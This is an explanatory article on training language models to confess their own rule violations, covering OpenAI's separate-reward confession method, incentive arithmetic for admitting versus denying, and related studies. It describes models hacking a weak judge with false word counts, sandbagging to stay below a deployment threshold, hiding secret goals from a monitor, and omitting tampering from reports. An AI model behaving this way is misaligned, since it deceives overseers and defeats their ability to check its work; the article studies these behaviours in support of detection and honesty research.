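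| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Sample of real conversations | about 4.8% | about 2.1% |

The last row comes from an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the new reward.

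This method works because the developers created the obstacles, so they knew that an admission was true. On ordinary tasks, they often don't know whether a model took a shortcut. They can still ask, but then the reward has to make admitting it worthwhile.

### When denial costs less than admission

Suppose a single reward covers both the task and the model's report on it, and the model has broken a rule. If the model admits this, it loses 1 point. If it denies it, it loses 2 points when the judge catches the denial and nothing otherwise. If the judge catches 30% of denials, a denial loses it 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points on average, so training favours denial.

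In general, if an admission costs A, a caught denial costs D and the judge catches a share q of denials, admission is the better choice when qD is greater than A, or

q > A/D

In the example, the judge would have to catch more than half of all denials. Making admission cheaper lowers that threshold:

| Share of denials caught | Average cost of denying | Better choice if admitting costs 1 | Better choice if admitting costs 0.5 |
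|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | Deny | Deny |
| 30% | 0.6 | Deny | Admit |
| 50% | 1.0 | Equal | Admit |
| 70% | 1.4 | Admit | Admit |

A designer who knew that the judge caught 30% of denials could set the penalty for admitting a violation at 0.5. The model would then admit the violation and still be penalized almost as much as before. But detection rates vary. If the judge catches a subtle violation only 5% of the time, the expected penalty for denying it is 0.1, and the model does better by hiding it.

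Admitting a violation beats denying it at every detection rate above zero only if the admission carries no penalty. But if a single reward covers both the task and the confession, an admission without a penalty also cancels the penalty for the violation, so the model can break the rule, admit it and keep whatever it gained.

### Two outputs, two rewards

Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to avoid this trade-off in December 2025. In their method, described in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model first answers as usual. A system message then prompts it for a confession, a second output in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

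The answer earns a reward for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities. A separate judge scores the confession for completeness, accuracy and coverage of uncertainties. This second reward trains only the confession, and nothing in the confession affects the answer's reward. The task judge can still penalize a violation it finds in the answer, but admitting the violation adds no further penalty.

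According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained confessions and task performance on different examples. In 25% of cases, the model did a task and then confessed, and training rewarded the accuracy of the confession instead of success at the task.

The dominance test can use a simplified confession reward of 1 if the judge accepts the confession and 0 if it doesn't. With a perfect judge, admitting a real violation earns 1 and denying it earns 0, whatever reward the answer itself earned. If the answer followed the rules, the confession rewards are reversed. Accurate reporting therefore dominates both always admitting a violation and always denying one.

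If the judge makes mistakes, honesty earns more than lying only when the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials. A judge that catches 30% of false denials accepts the other 70%, so it must accept more than 70% of true admissions. That threshold is easier to reach than it sounds, because a model that hard-coded the answers to a test can point to the line where it did so.

### Misbehaving in order to confess

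A model might also gain by breaking a rule to have something easy to confess. Suppose an answer that follows the rules earns an average of 0.6 on the task, and its confession earns 0.8 because the judge sometimes doubts a claim of full compliance. An answer with an obvious violation earns 0.5 on the task and 0.98 for its confession.

If training added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole output, the model would earn 1.40 for following the rules and 1.48 for breaking them. This would reward misbehavior, just as some formulas for confidence and self-grades reward deliberate errors. With separate rewards, training adjusts the answer using only the answer's own reward, which is higher for following the rules (0.6) than for breaking them (0.5).

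Even with separate rewards, training the confession changes parameters that the model also uses to write answers, so it could still affect those answers by accident. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that stays switched off while the model writes its main answer.

Developers could also undo the separation by using confessions to train away the behaviour that the model admitted, which would again give it an incentive to hide violations. ML Safety Newsletter warns that such training would select for both well-behaved models and dishonest ones.

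### What GPT-5 Thinking confessed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, reports 12 evaluations, including tests of hallucination, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules) and an impossible coding task. In 11 of them, the model confessed in at least half the cases where it had misbehaved.

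In OpenAI's headline result, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases, averaged over the evaluations. The percentage is of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so a model that misbehaved 4.4% of the time and never confessed would get the same figure.

The five hallucination tests allow a closer look:

| Answer | Confessed | Did not confess |
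|---|---|---|
| Contained a hallucination | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Contained no hallucination | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed after about 21% of answers without hallucinations. Roughly one in five confessions was false. These rates are approximate because the published shares add up to only 95.3%.

OpenAI attributes most of the errors to confusion, for example when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed a mistake. It also found that confessions still worked when the model answered without reasoning first.

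### A judge that could not count

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the trained model learned to exploit this by adding "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length.

As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the word limits, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure. In one letter, it labelled its sentences with false word counts, then confessed that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words.

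The same judge could be fooled by an answer and still reward an honest confession because the confession was easier to check. The judge had to count every sentence to check the letter, but only the one the model pointed out to check the confession.

The experiment did not include a run with the same task reward but no confession training, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the confession reward. The model might have become better at recognizing the trick by using it more often.

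### Why honesty might be the easiest strategy

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty will usually be the easiest way for a model to earn the confession reward. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the reward model with a fake solution, so faking earns more. In the confession, even if a false denial would fool the judge half the time, admitting the fake earns more as long as the judge accepts the admission more than half the time.

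Barak and colleagues expect serious, intentional violations to be the easiest to confess, since the model can show exactly what it did. Subtle faults are harder to confess. A reader's comment on their post describes a model that has tampered with a measurement in a complicated way. In this example, the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering if the model leaves it out, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it inaccurate. The model could then earn more by confessing to a few small faults and leaving out the tampering.

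The penalty needed to fix this follows from the condition for admission. If a misunderstood explanation loses the model 1 point, honesty loses it 0.05 points on average. Leaving out the tampering loses it, on average, 0.001 times the penalty for a detected omission, so that penalty has to exceed 50 points. A co-author of the post replied that the team was adding a heavy penalty for omitting any tampering or judgement call, and exploring ways to give the judge more computing power than the model.

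A heavy penalty for omitting faults can lead a model to confess to many faults that don't exist. If it loses 50 points for omitting a fault and 1 point for a false admission, it does better by confessing to any fault that it thinks has more than about a 2% chance of being real and detected.

Another comment on the post points out that the model could learn to report whatever a human reviewer would notice, even when it has information that something else went wrong. Larger penalties don't solve this problem, because the judge can't reward a true confession over a false one if it can't tell them apart. DeepSeekMath-V2 has the same weakness, since its self-grade reward depends on agreement with the verifier.

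### Which faults stay hidden

A model can't knowingly confess a fault it hasn't noticed. If it misremembers a date and has no sign that the date is wrong, it will honestly report that its answer is correct. Extra checking could help, such as counting every word before reporting whether the answer meets a word limit. The confession reward encourages such checks only if they make the report accurate often enough to justify the effort.

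The model also has to recognize which facts matter. Barak and colleagues tested a newer version of the training on several evaluations, each with its own definition of bad behaviour. After training, the model was more likely to say that the behaviour had made it fail an objective, instead of saying only that it was unsure. Training changed little when no bad behaviour had occurred.

The results got worse on one evaluation, which tested for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. Its instructions said that OpenAI would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. In most of the cases counted as missed confessions, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. A developer who read these confessions could mistake a deliberate failure for an ordinary one.

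A confession in a fixed format can also leave out faults that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues therefore see confessions as an addition to monitoring the model's written reasoning. In an early comparison, an automated monitor often did worse when given the confession than when given the reasoning, though confessions improved its results in some tests. They note that many of these tests measured how a hint or bias influenced the answer, which a confession isn't designed to report.

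### Asking directly, and false confessions

Developers can also ask for a self-report without training the model to give one. Guo and colleagues found in 2026 that a task-specific instruction to report problems reduced deceptive reporting when tools failed, according to *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026).

That paper tested a structured self-report that the model wrote in the same response as its answer. The self-report mirrored the answer's prose, as in the paper's title. A confession is requested after the answer, and training rewards it for accuracy. The paper is a single case study of a prompted self-report, so it can't show which of these two differences matters.

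Direct questions can also lead models to admit to things they never did. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about four traits they had not been specially trained to have, such as inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama 3.3 70B admitted to them on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models.

False confessions matter most when real violations are rare. Suppose 5% of a model's answers contain a serious violation, and the model confesses to all of them but also confesses falsely after 20% of its other answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it would make 50 true confessions and 190 false ones. Someone would have to check all 240, and about four in five would be false alarms.

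### Teaching admission by example

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) used no reward when teaching a model to report on itself. They wrote 385 factual questions and used each twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, to make 770 examples. In each example, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to imitate both the answers and the replies, a method they call self-report fine-tuning.

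The researchers then gave the model much longer tasks with a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and instructed it to keep the goal confidential. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had any hidden goals.

The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal. The fine-tuned model admitted it almost every time, and it claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Further questions revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. The training didn't stop the model from pursuing the hidden goals, or from hiding them from an automated monitor while it worked.

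Part of the effect may come from the model becoming less obedient, because an honest reply required it to ignore its instructions. In a separate test, the model followed system instructions over conflicting user requests 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was unlikely to be the main cause. The hidden goals were written in the model's instructions, so the method might work less well on goals that a model picks up during training and can't describe.

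In one variation, the researchers trained the model only on the admissions and supplied the wrong answers as text. The model no longer revealed any details of its hidden goals. The original training seems to have worked mainly because the model had learned to give false answers itself and then admit them.

The other variation used questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training the model to call its answers false removed most of the benefit, even though those reports were correct, and training it to call the answers true restored much of it. The method therefore depends more on whether reports match the model's beliefs than on whether they match the facts.

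To avoid side effects, a developer can leave the working model unchanged and use a fine-tuned copy only to answer questions about the working model's transcripts. Li and colleagues found that this copy detected hidden goals nearly as well. But it revealed fewer details and could be misled by an innocent cover story in its instructions.

### Better honesty or more thorough reports

If training improves honesty mainly where a model would otherwise misreport, OpenAI's main results are hard to interpret. The tests tempted the model to misbehave in its answers but weren't designed to elicit lies in its confessions. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training, and a review of its errors at that stage found no deliberate omissions. The improvement may have come from more thorough reports rather than greater honesty.

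The distinction may matter little to a developer looking for faults, since a careful report is useful either way. It matters more if a future model has a reason to hide something, because thoroughness on ordinary tasks doesn't show what that model would do. The word-count experiment comes closer to such a case, because the model learned to mislead the judge in its answers and still admitted it afterwards.

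Some evidence also suggests that a separate output isn't necessary. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained models to be more honest in ordinary conversation, and the average honesty rate in five unfamiliar settings rose from 27% to 52%. Training models to use a special block of text reserved for honest answers did no better. A more direct test of OpenAI's method would start with a model that gives false confessions when asked, train it to confess on unrelated tasks, and check whether the false confessions stop.
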